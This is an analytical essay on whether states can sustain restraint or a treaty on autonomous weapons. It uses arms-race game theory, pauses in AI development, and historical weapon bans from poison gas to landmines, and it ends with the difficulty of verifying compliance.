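In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by one point if it builds, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. The claim that restraint puts a state at a disadvantage is entirely correct here, and people often assume that autonomous weapons fit this case. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on strategic dilemmas, casts the model as a defence minister who must limit these weapons or deploy them quickly, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.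 Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to deploy them quickly. The scenario assumes those payoffs, so neither choice is evidence about whether real ministers face them.

In the stag hunt, the reward for building alone drops from 4 to 2. That might happen if the weapons won few battles, or if other countries punished the first state to field them. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together, but only if none leaves to chase a rabbit. If both states refrain, neither gains by building, but if both build, neither wants to be the only one to stop.

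What a government should do then depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to refrain. If that probability is *p*, refraining is worth 3*p* + *b*(1 − *p*) on average, and building is worth *ap* + (1 − *p*). Refraining is better when *p* is greater than

(1 − *b*) / ((3 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)).

The numerator is what a state loses by refraining while its rival builds. The denominator is that loss plus what the state gains by refraining when its rival does too. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, the threshold is one half. If building alone were worth 2.8, still less than mutual restraint, a government would have to be more than five-sixths sure that its rival would refrain.

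In a game of chicken, both sides do worst if both build. This could be true of weapons that make a border clash more likely to escalate. A government that is sure its rival will build does better to hold back, because it then gets 1.5 instead of 1, even though the rival gets 4. Each state would like to commit to building first so that the other backs down, but if both commit, each gets 1. With these scores, a government that is unsure what its rival will do does better on average by holding back only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to build.

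The prediction that rivals will build the weapons anyway therefore supports building them in the first two games and refraining in the third. To justify building, a state must show that refraining would leave it weaker than if both had built, not just weaker than its rival.

### Restraint on condition

Because states face this choice again every year, a state can refrain as long as its rival does, and build from then on if it catches the rival building. This strategy can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma.

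Suppose it takes *k* periods to discover cheating. The cheat gets *a* in each of those periods and 1 in every later one, while a state that keeps the bargain gets 3 every time. Governments also care less about the future than the present, partly because they may lose office or go to war before it arrives. Let the discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one. Keeping the bargain is at least as good as cheating when

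3/(1 − *d*) ≥ *a*(1 − *d*<sup>*k*</sup>)/(1 − *d*) + *d*<sup>*k*</sup>/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (*a* − 3)/(*a* − 1).

With *a* = 4, the right-hand side is one third. If the rival discovers cheating after one period, restraint holds for any government with a *d* of at least 0.33. If discovery takes five periods, *d* must be at least about 0.80. The longer cheating can go unnoticed, the more a government has to care about the future to resist it.

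A government that sees a one-in-four chance each year of a war that would end the bargain has a *d* of at most 0.75. It would keep the bargain if discovery took three years, but not if it took four. Detection can take time, as long as it comes before the cheat has gained more than it stands to lose. The more a government would gain by cheating, the sooner detection has to come. If building alone were worth 10, the same government would cheat even if its rival would find out within a year.

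The calculation assumes that the victim can recover after discovering the cheating. If the cheat has already won a war, it is too late to build in response. But a hidden arsenal deters nobody until its owner reveals it, so a cheat may gain less than *a* in the meantime. The threat to build also has to be believable, which is doubtful in chicken because a state that finds its rival building would rather keep holding back.

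*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works through a similar problem for two countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered secret advance 3.2, a race 1.0, and waiting while the other advances 0.6. The threat to resume is believable because racing is worth more than waiting. A 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so a defence ministry might reasonably want a better chance of catching it.

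Gan also points out that computers keep improving during a pause. In the example, a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that cheats two years later needs less than six. Commercial chips and navigation software will also keep improving under a ban on autonomous weapons, so inspections that are fast enough in the first year may be too slow by the fifth. These calculations don't show how quickly anyone could detect real cheating.

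### Does game theory rule out a treaty?

In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Sam Wallace, a critic of the proposal, then disagreed with the letter's organisers over whether game theory rules out such a treaty. It does if states play a prisoner's dilemma only once. Each state would sign and then build the weapons anyway, because a signature alone doesn't change the payoffs.

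But governments negotiate treaties partly to change the payoffs. Inspections shorten the time that cheating stays hidden, and sanctions reduce what a cheat gains. In a stag hunt, a treaty might work without any penalties, by giving each government a good reason to expect the other to refrain. Wallace's side therefore also needs to claim that no treaty could change the payoffs or the expectations enough. Game theory can't establish that claim, because it depends on facts about inspections and weapons.

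Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who helped publish the letter, had a similar argument with the philosopher Jai Galliott, who thought UN bans were virtually useless. Writing in The Conversation in August 2015, Walsh replied that several had worked, and complained that Galliott never said where an arms race would end. The letter predicted that it would end in disaster for humanity.

If they were right, a score of 1 for both building is much too high, but correcting it would not remove the temptation to build. If the score is −2 instead, a state whose rival builds does better to refrain and get 0, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. But building alone is still worth 4, and a reckless government may gamble that its rival will back down. Walsh's question is a good reason to want a treaty, but states might still break it even if building could end in disaster.

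Another of the letter's drafters worried that states care about how they compare with their rivals (relative gains) as well as how they do themselves. Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* quotes Bob Work, then US deputy defense secretary, who feared that letting American technical superiority erode too much would undermine deterrence. We can add this concern about relative gains to the game by subtracting part of the rival's score from a state's own. In the stag hunt, once a government subtracts more than a third of the rival's score, building is better whatever the rival does. A government that cares only about the difference between the scores will build in all three games.

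### How peaceful states end up arming

Governments can enter an arms race even if none of them wants to attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that this happens because much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe, a problem he called the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize German colonies and trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, saw a threat of invasion.

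Jervis thought the fear of being exploited (a low *b* in the game) drove the dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States was safe enough to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while. Supporters of the programme expected a Soviet lead to be catastrophic. The United States could probably survive a temporary Chinese lead in autonomous drones too, but a small country might not survive a similar lead by a hostile neighbour.

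He also cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about a proposed railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer recommended building it after considering what would happen if Britain built a railway, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did. Someone who says only that rivals will build autonomous weapons anyway also leaves out the possibility that neither side will build them.

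According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Their combinations give four situations:

- If attack is easier and the weapons look alike, even peaceful states must arm like aggressors, and a crisis gives each a reason to strike first.
- If defence is easier but the weapons look alike, states still alarm one another, but less. Jervis thought most of history was closest to this.
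- If attack is easier but the weapons differ, aggression is possible, but peaceful states can recognise one another and get some warning.
- If defence is easier and the weapons differ, peaceful states have little to fear from one another.

Autonomous weapons don't all belong in one of these categories. A fixed gun that shoots down drones can't occupy a neighbour's territory, so it is much less alarming than a drone that crosses a border to search for soldiers. But defences can also support an attack. Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons to cover the battlefield, and autonomous defences against drones could protect an advancing army in the same way.

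Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is less hopeful about defence. If defending is easier than attacking, peaceful and aggressive states will both buy defensive weapons, so other states can infer little about a state's motives from these purchases. A peaceful state then has to make large concessions to prove that it is peaceful. On this view, a state would not reassure anyone by promising not to build drones that its military didn't want.

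Jervis warned against seeing the security dilemma everywhere. In the 1930s Britain treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances, and its attempts to reassure him helped lead to the war that devastated Europe. Fear of rivals may explain part of Russia's drone programme, but Russia is also using drones to conquer territory, and reassurance would not change that aim.

### Racing at the expense of safety

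States that have decided to race still choose how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They thought the model could also apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety level is highest wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team values a rival's success no more than a disaster.

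Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety.

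When *μ* = 1 and two teams have full enmity, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, their risk falls to zero.

In the two-team example, more information surprisingly raises the risk from a half to two thirds, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone learns everyone's. A leader who can see a close competitor behind cuts safety to stay in front. The model does not cover inspections under a ban, because its teams cannot agree to stop and they learn only who is ahead. Inspectors enforcing a ban would tell each state whether its rival was racing at all.

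The model helps to explain why an army might skimp on testing, as critics of the Pentagon's new command fear. But it fits weapons badly in other ways, because no country wins a drone race once and for all, and a faulty drone usually harms people near it rather than both countries equally. The percentages therefore don't apply to drones, though more rivals and greater hostility would plausibly lead to less testing.

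The risk of a disaster that both sides would share can also change whether they race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is dangerous enough to be a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms and find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low, racing and restraint are both stable when it is moderate, and only restraint is stable when it is high. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide their progress for a while. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they use a related model and find that racing for ever can become self-enforcing if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped.

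However, danger does not always lead to restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Racing makes sense if each player expects the other to cause the disaster anyway, because holding back would then give up the prize without making anyone safer. For autonomous weapons, a shared disaster would most likely mean escalation to a major war. These models therefore support restraint more strongly for weapons that might threaten nuclear forces than for drones that hunt tanks.

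### Beyond two states

Most governments have more than one rival. Suppose that restraint pays only if every rival refrains, that the rivals decide independently, and that a government needs at least an even chance that all of them will refrain. With three rivals, each must be about 79% likely to refrain, and with five, about 87%. Winston Churchill had a similar worry about small countries buying warships when he ran the British navy. "It is sport to them. It is death to us," he complained, because the ships might end up on the enemy's side.

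Armed groups don't sign treaties, and a government can't deter them by threatening to build the same weapons. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also describes the danger that terrorists will get cheap autonomous weapons. That danger is a good reason to build defences against drones rather than drones that hunt people. If terrorists are likely to copy or steal what states develop, building alone is also worth less to the state that does it. If this lowers the payoff from building alone, *a*, from 4 to below 3, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

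The game also treats a state as one person with one set of interests. A contractor or a new military command can gain from a weapon that leaves the country worse off. So can leaders who want to attack without risking their own soldiers. Even a government that wants restraint cannot bind the next one, and its rivals know that.

A state can also fund research, test prototypes and keep a factory ready without fielding autonomous weapons. The World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) reported that few states had renounced these weapons, and that most major military powers were keeping their options open while saying they had no plans to develop them. If a rival builds, a state that has prepared this way will be exposed for less time, which raises *b*. In the stag hunt, if *b* rises from 0 to 0.5, a government needs to see only a one-third chance that its rival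 will refrain, instead of one-half, for refraining to be worthwhile.

Preparation can therefore make restraint safer. But it also lets a state break an agreement faster, and a rival may find it hard to tell preparation from cheating. Jervis described the same difficulty with research on hunting submarines. A country needed this research to know whether its own missile submarines were safe, but could also use it to find the other side's.

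### Which game are they playing?

We can't tell which of the three games two rivals are in just because both are building. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would build whatever the other did. In a stag hunt, they may build because they don't trust each other, and in chicken, because each expects the other to give way. To tell the games apart, we would need to know what a government would do if it were certain of its rival's choice. If the rival had stopped, a government in a stag hunt would stop too, but one in either of the other games would build. If the rival was going to build, only a government in chicken would refrain.

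Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, surveyed US senators and stand-ins for the Soviet political elite about nuclear weapons. The answers suggested a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side most wants both to disarm but believes that the other most wants to arm alone. The stand-ins' answers are weak evidence of what Soviet leaders wanted, and senators may not admit to wanting an advantage. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, wrote that the two countries' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War.

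A government could also learn from how its rival responds to a limited concession. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) reports a laboratory experiment in which disarmament initiatives won more cooperation from people in a perceptual dilemma than from people in a prisoner's dilemma. The United States could, for example, suspend work on drones that search for people for one year, and say what it would need to see from China to extend the suspension. If China stopped similar work and let outsiders check, that would be good evidence of a stag hunt. If China carried on, the result would be harder to interpret, because China might be exploiting the pause or might not believe it was real. Jervis recommended dividing a large bargain into small steps so that neither side loses much if the other cheats.

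The answer probably depends on the weapon and the rivals. Russia and Ukraine are close to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because each could lose battles this month by refraining alone and neither has much reason to protect a long-term bargain. China and the United States may be in a stag hunt over cheap drones that kill people, because these drones could erode the military lead both countries have over weaker states. A prisoner's dilemma seems more likely over long-range drones that attack ships, where a head start might decide a war for Taiwan. Better evidence of how much military advantage each weapon gives would help settle this, as would knowing whether either government would still want the weapon if it were sure the other had given it up.

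## What happened when states gave up weapons their rivals could build

Governments have given up weapons that their rivals could still build, sometimes alone and sometimes by treaty. These cases can test the claims behind the arms-race objection. If restraint is futile, rivals should have carried on regardless. If it also puts a state at a disadvantage, the states that held back should have suffered for it, and those that cheated should have gained. Rivals did carry on in several cases, but it was much less common for the states that held back to end up worse off.

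### Nixon and the Soviet germ programme

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. He asked for nothing from the Soviet Union in return. The weapons had worked in trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, when American aircraft sprayed germs that infected test animals across a wide area.

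Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". His advisers also argued that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, so the United States did not need biological weapons of its own. And because biological weapons are much cheaper than nuclear ones, showing that they worked would mainly help weaker states threaten the United States.

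The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbade all its members to develop, make or stockpile these weapons, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and, within about two years, set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a huge expansion of the Soviet programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

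Opponents of restraint can fairly say that the Soviet Union exploited it. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued after the United States renounced such weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention disarmed only the side that complied with it. The American renunciation may not even have been believable, since Soviet scientists later said their superiors had assured them that the Americans were still making the weapons in secret.

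But it is hard to find anything the United States lost. The Soviet Union won no battle or concession with its biological weapons, and the people they are known to have killed were Soviet citizens. When the Soviet programme was exposed, the United States could have left the convention and rebuilt its own arsenal, but it chose not to, evidently because it still thought itself better off without one. The futility and selection claims were right about Soviet behaviour, but the disadvantage that was supposed to follow never appeared.

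The United States could give up biological weapons under Nixon because its nuclear weapons gave it another way to deter a germ attack. A country without nuclear weapons would have taken a bigger risk by doing the same.

### Poison gas from Ypres to Syria

At a conference in The Hague in 1899, European powers banned projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. Germany argued that it had broken no rule, because cylinders are not projectiles. Britain was using chlorine by September.

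The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its possession. Many governments reserved the right to use gas if an enemy did so first. All the main powers therefore entered the Second World War with stocks of gas, but hardly any used it in battle. The main exception was Japan, which used it against China, which could not retaliate in kind. Britain planned to gas German troops if they invaded.

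Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint. So does the fact that gas was of limited use against soldiers with masks, which generals had not known in 1915. The states still had their gas, so the war is good evidence that a state can hold back as long as its enemy does too, but it doesn't support giving up a weapon alone.

Iraq joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931, but from 1983 to 1988 it used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, which at first could not respond in kind. The gas injured or killed tens of thousands of Iranians. Iraq also gassed the town of Halabja, killing thousands of Kurds. Iran developed chemical weapons during the war and, by some accounts, used them. Foreign governments did little to punish Iraq, and several kept helping it. This is the strongest case for the claim that lacking a weapon leads to deaths, although Iran had no chemical arsenal to give up when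 the war began.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus. The convention bans possession as well as use. Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors had not found everything, and it used sarin again in 2017.

Syria's violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention killed civilians in rebel-held towns, who had no part in the treaty and no chemical weapons of their own. The violations did not put other members at a military disadvantage, and none withdrew to rebuild a chemical arsenal. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the members' declared stocks, which had once totaled more than 70,000 tonnes.

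### The ban on blinding lasers

In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, even though rivals could have built them. Human Rights Watch (1995) reported that Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, had shown a "laser disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines that spring and advertised that it could injure eyes. Toby Walsh noted in The Conversation that the United States had developed blinding lasers too.

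Twenty years after states banned blinding lasers, the law professor Rebecca Crootof wrote that no party had broken the ban and that no state had used such a laser in war. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* offered the ban as the model for prohibiting autonomous weapons before armies came to depend on them.

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that armies had given up very little. They may still use lasers to aim weapons, even if the beam blinds someone by accident. They may also use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily and often serve the same purpose, as American troops found in Iraq. The protocol protects only "unenhanced vision", a limit that Vice's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons* highlights.

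The ban on blinding lasers disproves the strongest form of the claim that bans are futile, which is that rivals will build whatever they can. China accepted the ban even though it already had a blinding laser to sell and a brochure advertising it. But nobody expected to lose a war for lack of blinding lasers, so the case doesn't show whether China would also give up a weapon that might win one.

### The submarine rule

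Under the old law of naval war, a warship could sink an enemy merchant ship only after stopping it and getting the crew to safety. Submarines could hardly do this because they had no room for prisoners, and once they surfaced to give a warning, a ship could sink them with a single gun or by ramming them.

In the first months of the First World War, German submarines mostly obeyed the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning. In February 1915, after Britain had declared the North Sea a military area, Germany announced that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. In May a submarine torpedoed the liner *Lusitania*, killing nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them American. After protests from Washington, Germany put some limits on its submarine attacks for parts of 1915 and 1916, but it dropped them for good in early 1917, and the United States entered the war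 that April.

Britain had helped to make the rule unworkable by arming merchant ships and telling their captains to fire on submarines or ram them, while still claiming that the ships were civilian. A German captain who followed the rule and surfaced to give a warning risked his crew's lives, because the ship he was warning could use the chance to attack.

After the war, Britain proposed banning submarines. France and others refused, and treaties of 1930 and 1936 only repeated the old rule. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to follow the rule. That evening one of them sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, apparently by mistake, and within weeks Germany was adding exceptions. The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over this kind of attack, but on 7 December 1941, hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered "unrestricted air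 and submarine warfare" against Japan.

The submarine rule is an awkward precedent for the restrictions in the two-tier approach. The governments that signed it may well have meant to follow it, but it required submarines to give up the stealth that made them useful. Requiring a drone to break off its attack when it loses contact with its operator would similarly take away an ability that makes it useful.

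### Mines and cluster munitions without the great powers

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans its members from making, storing, transferring or using anti-personnel mines. China, India, Russia and the United States never joined, so the treaty is a fair test of whether a ban can achieve anything without the strongest armies.

The Mine Ban Treaty achieved a lot among its members. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), a yearly survey by the campaign behind the treaty, 94 of them have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines. The survey now lists 12 countries, all outside the treaty, that still make or acquire them or have not ruled out doing so. The campaign believes only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea are actively producing or developing them.

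The treaty also seems to have influenced the United States for a time. Abramson (2026) writes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that American forces used no banned mines after the treaty except in one incident in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States also made no new ones and spent more than any other country on clearing old ones. Some of that restraint was easy because the country was not defending its own territory. The restraint didn't last. The Biden administration sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and in December 2025 Hegseth removed the geographic limits on using them and let senior commanders decide when to lay mines that switch themselves off.

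The treaty did not restrain Russia or Myanmar. Russia has mined large parts of Ukraine, and both Myanmar's army and the militias fighting it use mines widely. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, 1,891 of them in Myanmar. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the total partly to new use, production and acquisition. But the total is a poor measure of whether the ban is working. Syria's casualties, for example, rose by more than half to 1,602, mainly because people returned home after the war to land that was already mined.

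The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions has a similar record. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts 124 member countries, but Russia, Ukraine and the United States have not joined. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making cluster munitions in 2016 and complained that politics had made it hard to get foreign sales approved. Yet Russia and Ukraine have fired them in large numbers, and from 2023 the United States supplied Ukraine from its old stocks. Human Rights Watch reported in September that civilian casualties were rising, and Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, describes new risks that more countries will buy these weapons.

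Stigmatizing a weapon without the great powers' support therefore restrained governments and companies that cared about their reputation and could manage without the weapon, but not armies fighting for territory or survival.

### Why Russia's neighbours left

In March 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland said they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland followed in April. Lithuania had just become the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. The Baltic states' withdrawals from the mine treaty took effect in December 2025, and Finland's and Poland's early in 2026. Abramson calls this the largest number of withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

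All five border Russia, and they gave much the same reason. Stohl writes in *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention* that the first four wanted every available tool to prevent or counter Russian aggression. Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* adds that Russia never joined the treaty, which gave it a military edge over the countries that did. These democracies had kept their treaty commitments for years before they acted on the arms-race objection.

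The best argument for leaving the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, is that mines help a small population defend a long border. Finland has 5.6 million people and about 1,340 kilometres of border with Russia. Mines can hold up an attack where there are few soldiers, and in 2023 Russian minefields did much to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive. The treaty had always allowed anti-vehicle mines, but attacking infantry can clear these more easily when there are no anti-personnel mines around them.

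A commentary on ReliefWeb suggests that the withdrawals were mostly a signal of resolve, and that mines may hurt these countries' own citizens more than an invader. The concern about citizens is reasonable, since mines stay dangerous long after the fighting has moved on. But governments that only wanted to signal resolve could have stopped at announcing the withdrawals. Finland, Lithuania and Poland then planned to start making mines, and Finland planned to train conscripts to use them.

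The treaty's rules also gave them a reason to leave early. A withdrawal takes six months and cannot take effect while the country is at war. The negotiators presumably wanted to stop members from leaving just when the ban would protect people most, but the rule means that a government that fears an invasion has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, which is still a member, tried instead to "suspend" the treaty in July 2025, and the other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow this. Landmine Monitor has since found that Ukraine is using mines.

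Russia's neighbours were right that their membership of the mine ban treaty had not changed Russia's behaviour. It is less clear whether membership harmed them. Finland and Poland destroyed their stocks after joining in 2012 and now have to pay for new mines, but nobody invaded any of the five neighbours while they were members. Russia did invade Ukraine, but Ukraine had missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its mines and still had some to lay. None of these states complied with the ban during an invasion, so we don't know how much harm complying would have done.

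The treaty has survived the withdrawals. It still has 162 members, and Lebanon joined over the same period, although neighbouring Israel has not. European Interest's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Convention to enhance its defence capabilities* reports that Finland remains bound by the law of war and will keep supporting mine clearance. But states can apply the same reasoning to other weapons. CNA's *Lithuania moves to end nuclear weapon ban as 'situation getting worse'* (2026) reports that Lithuania's parliamentary parties agreed in July 2026 on a plan to lift the country's constitutional ban on nuclear weapons.

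### Which bans last

Crootof combined her study of past bans with a similar one by Sean Watts, another law professor, and listed twelve traits that make a ban more likely to succeed. It helps if the weapon is ineffective, if something else can do the same job, and if armies do not yet rely on it. It also helps if the ban is narrow and clear and if others can identify violations. She judged that only one of the twelve, an active public campaign, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The rest were irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable.

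Paul Scharre, who warned that a treaty might disarm only the law-abiding, reads the history similarly. He thinks military value matters most, and that governments weigh it against how horrible a weapon seems. In his view, a ban is more likely to hold if the rule is simple, states can see when others break it, and few states have to cooperate. He gives less weight than lawyers might to whether an agreement is legally binding, because governments have broken treaties and kept unwritten understandings.

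The evidence behind both accounts is thin. There are perhaps twenty or thirty well-documented attempts to ban or limit weapons, and with twelve traits to choose from, it is easy to explain any of them afterwards. The cases also aren't independent, since the bans on gas and germ weapons both grew out of a much older taboo on poison, and the campaign against cluster munitions copied the one against mines. Governments also tend to ban weapons they don't much want, so low military value will look essential to a successful ban even if a determined effort could have succeeded without it. Scharre's and Crootof's conditions are therefore more useful for identifying likely problems than for calculating a ban's odds of success.

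Given that caution, the scores can only be rough. Those for autonomous weapons are judgments, and they change a good deal if the ban covers only drones that search for people to attack.

| Condition | Blinding lasers | Submarines sinking merchant ships | All autonomous weapons | Drones that search for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Mostly met | Not met | Not met | Unclear |
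| Clear line | Met | Blurred in war | Not met | Partly met |
| Visible violation | Mostly met | Met | Mostly not met | Mostly not met |
| Early timing | Met | Not met | Not met | Partly met |

A ban on every autonomous weapon would require states to give up weapons of great military value, such as the automatic guns that ships need to stop missiles. Crootof noted in 2015 that autonomy is uniquely useful for tasks that require superhuman reactions. Militaries have more substitutes for drones that hunt people, though fewer where jamming is heavy or soldiers are scarce.

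The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies could settle on "no gas" in the Second World War without discussing it because the line was clear, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Bombing had no such line. Britain and Germany both tried at first to spare cities and hit only military targets, but their bombers were inaccurate. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and within weeks Germany was bombing London night after night.

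"No machine may choose a person to kill" is closer to "no gas" than any other proposed rule, though it is unclear how it applies to attacks on vehicles with people in them. The limits in the second tier look more like the rules on bombing and submarines. They might work in peacetime or in small wars, but the record gives little reason to expect them to hold in a long war between equals.

Even a narrow ban does worst on the condition that violations be visible. Gas leaves signs on its victims, but someone killed by a drone looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose them. *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer 2016) supports a ban but admits that full autonomy may be a matter of "flipping a software switch". The Soviet germ programme shows how long a state can hide a violation when nobody is allowed to inspect it, although inspectors might find ways to check software. Visibility alone doesn't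 make a ban hold, since states broke the submarine rule even though everyone could see it.

Supporters of a ban now have a weaker argument that it would come in time. Sauer wrote in 2016 that only precursors and demonstration models existed, and that a verifiable ban would be the best outcome while nobody had the weapons. Russia has since used a drone that can reportedly select targets by itself. But nobody has shown publicly that an army relies on drones that hunt people, so there may still be time for a narrow ban.

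Governments can still ban a weapon late, as they did with mines after laying them for decades. But banning a weapon early does not ensure that the ban will hold. The Hague conference of 1899 banned gas projectiles, bullets that expand in the body and bombs dropped from balloons, all of them fairly new. Armies have largely kept the ban on expanding bullets. The ban on balloon bombs was temporary, and it did not stop Germany from bombing Liège from an airship in August 1914. The gas ban failed the following spring. Governments that ban a weapon early give it up before they know how useful it is, and gas and aerial bombing turned out to be more useful than the delegates had supposed.

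Scharre points out that a ban is also harder to achieve when more countries must cooperate. Washington and Moscow could negotiate limits on long-range missiles between themselves because few other countries could build them. Dozens of countries could use commercial parts to assemble a drone that finds and attacks people, so a ban on such drones would need many more countries to cooperate.

Crootof preferred regulation. She thought states might regulate weapons they would not ban, as they had with nuclear weapons, and proposed a framework treaty with separate protocols on issues such as accountability and proliferation. Such a treaty is probably easier to negotiate than a ban. But the nuclear agreements she had in mind mostly limited what states built and deployed in peacetime, when the other side had time to check compliance. Limits on how an army uses drones in battle would face the pressures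 that ended the submarine rule.

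## Whether cheating on a ban could be detected

An inspector could examine a strike drone's wings, missiles and cameras without learning whether it needs a person's permission to attack. The same drone can wait for an operator's command or pick targets itself, depending on its software. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that converting such a drone could be as simple as throwing a software switch. Both are physicists and members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for a ban.

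Inspectors could ask to read the software, but Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject this as much too intrusive. Even if the armed forces agreed, they could load a different version soon after the inspectors left.

Nuclear inspectors had an easier job than inspectors of AI would have. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. Researchers can examine the inside of a neural network, but not yet well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

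A ban on every armed drone would be much easier to check, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible. But Altmann counts about 40 countries that already have armed drones, and he doesn't expect them to give the drones up soon.

### Why states turn inspectors away

A state could prove that it was keeping to an arms limit by letting inspectors look anywhere, so fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why rivals seldom agree to such limits. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse such inspections because the inspectors would also learn how to attack them.

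In their model, one state can arm in secret while its rival watches. Without inspectors, an agreement can hold only if

*d*[*q* + *t*(1 − *q*)]*S* ≥ *dqG* − *c*.

As before, *d* is the weight a government gives to the next period. *q* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and *t* is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most the rival can offer as a reward for complying. *G* is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, compared with being punished, and *c* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected profit.

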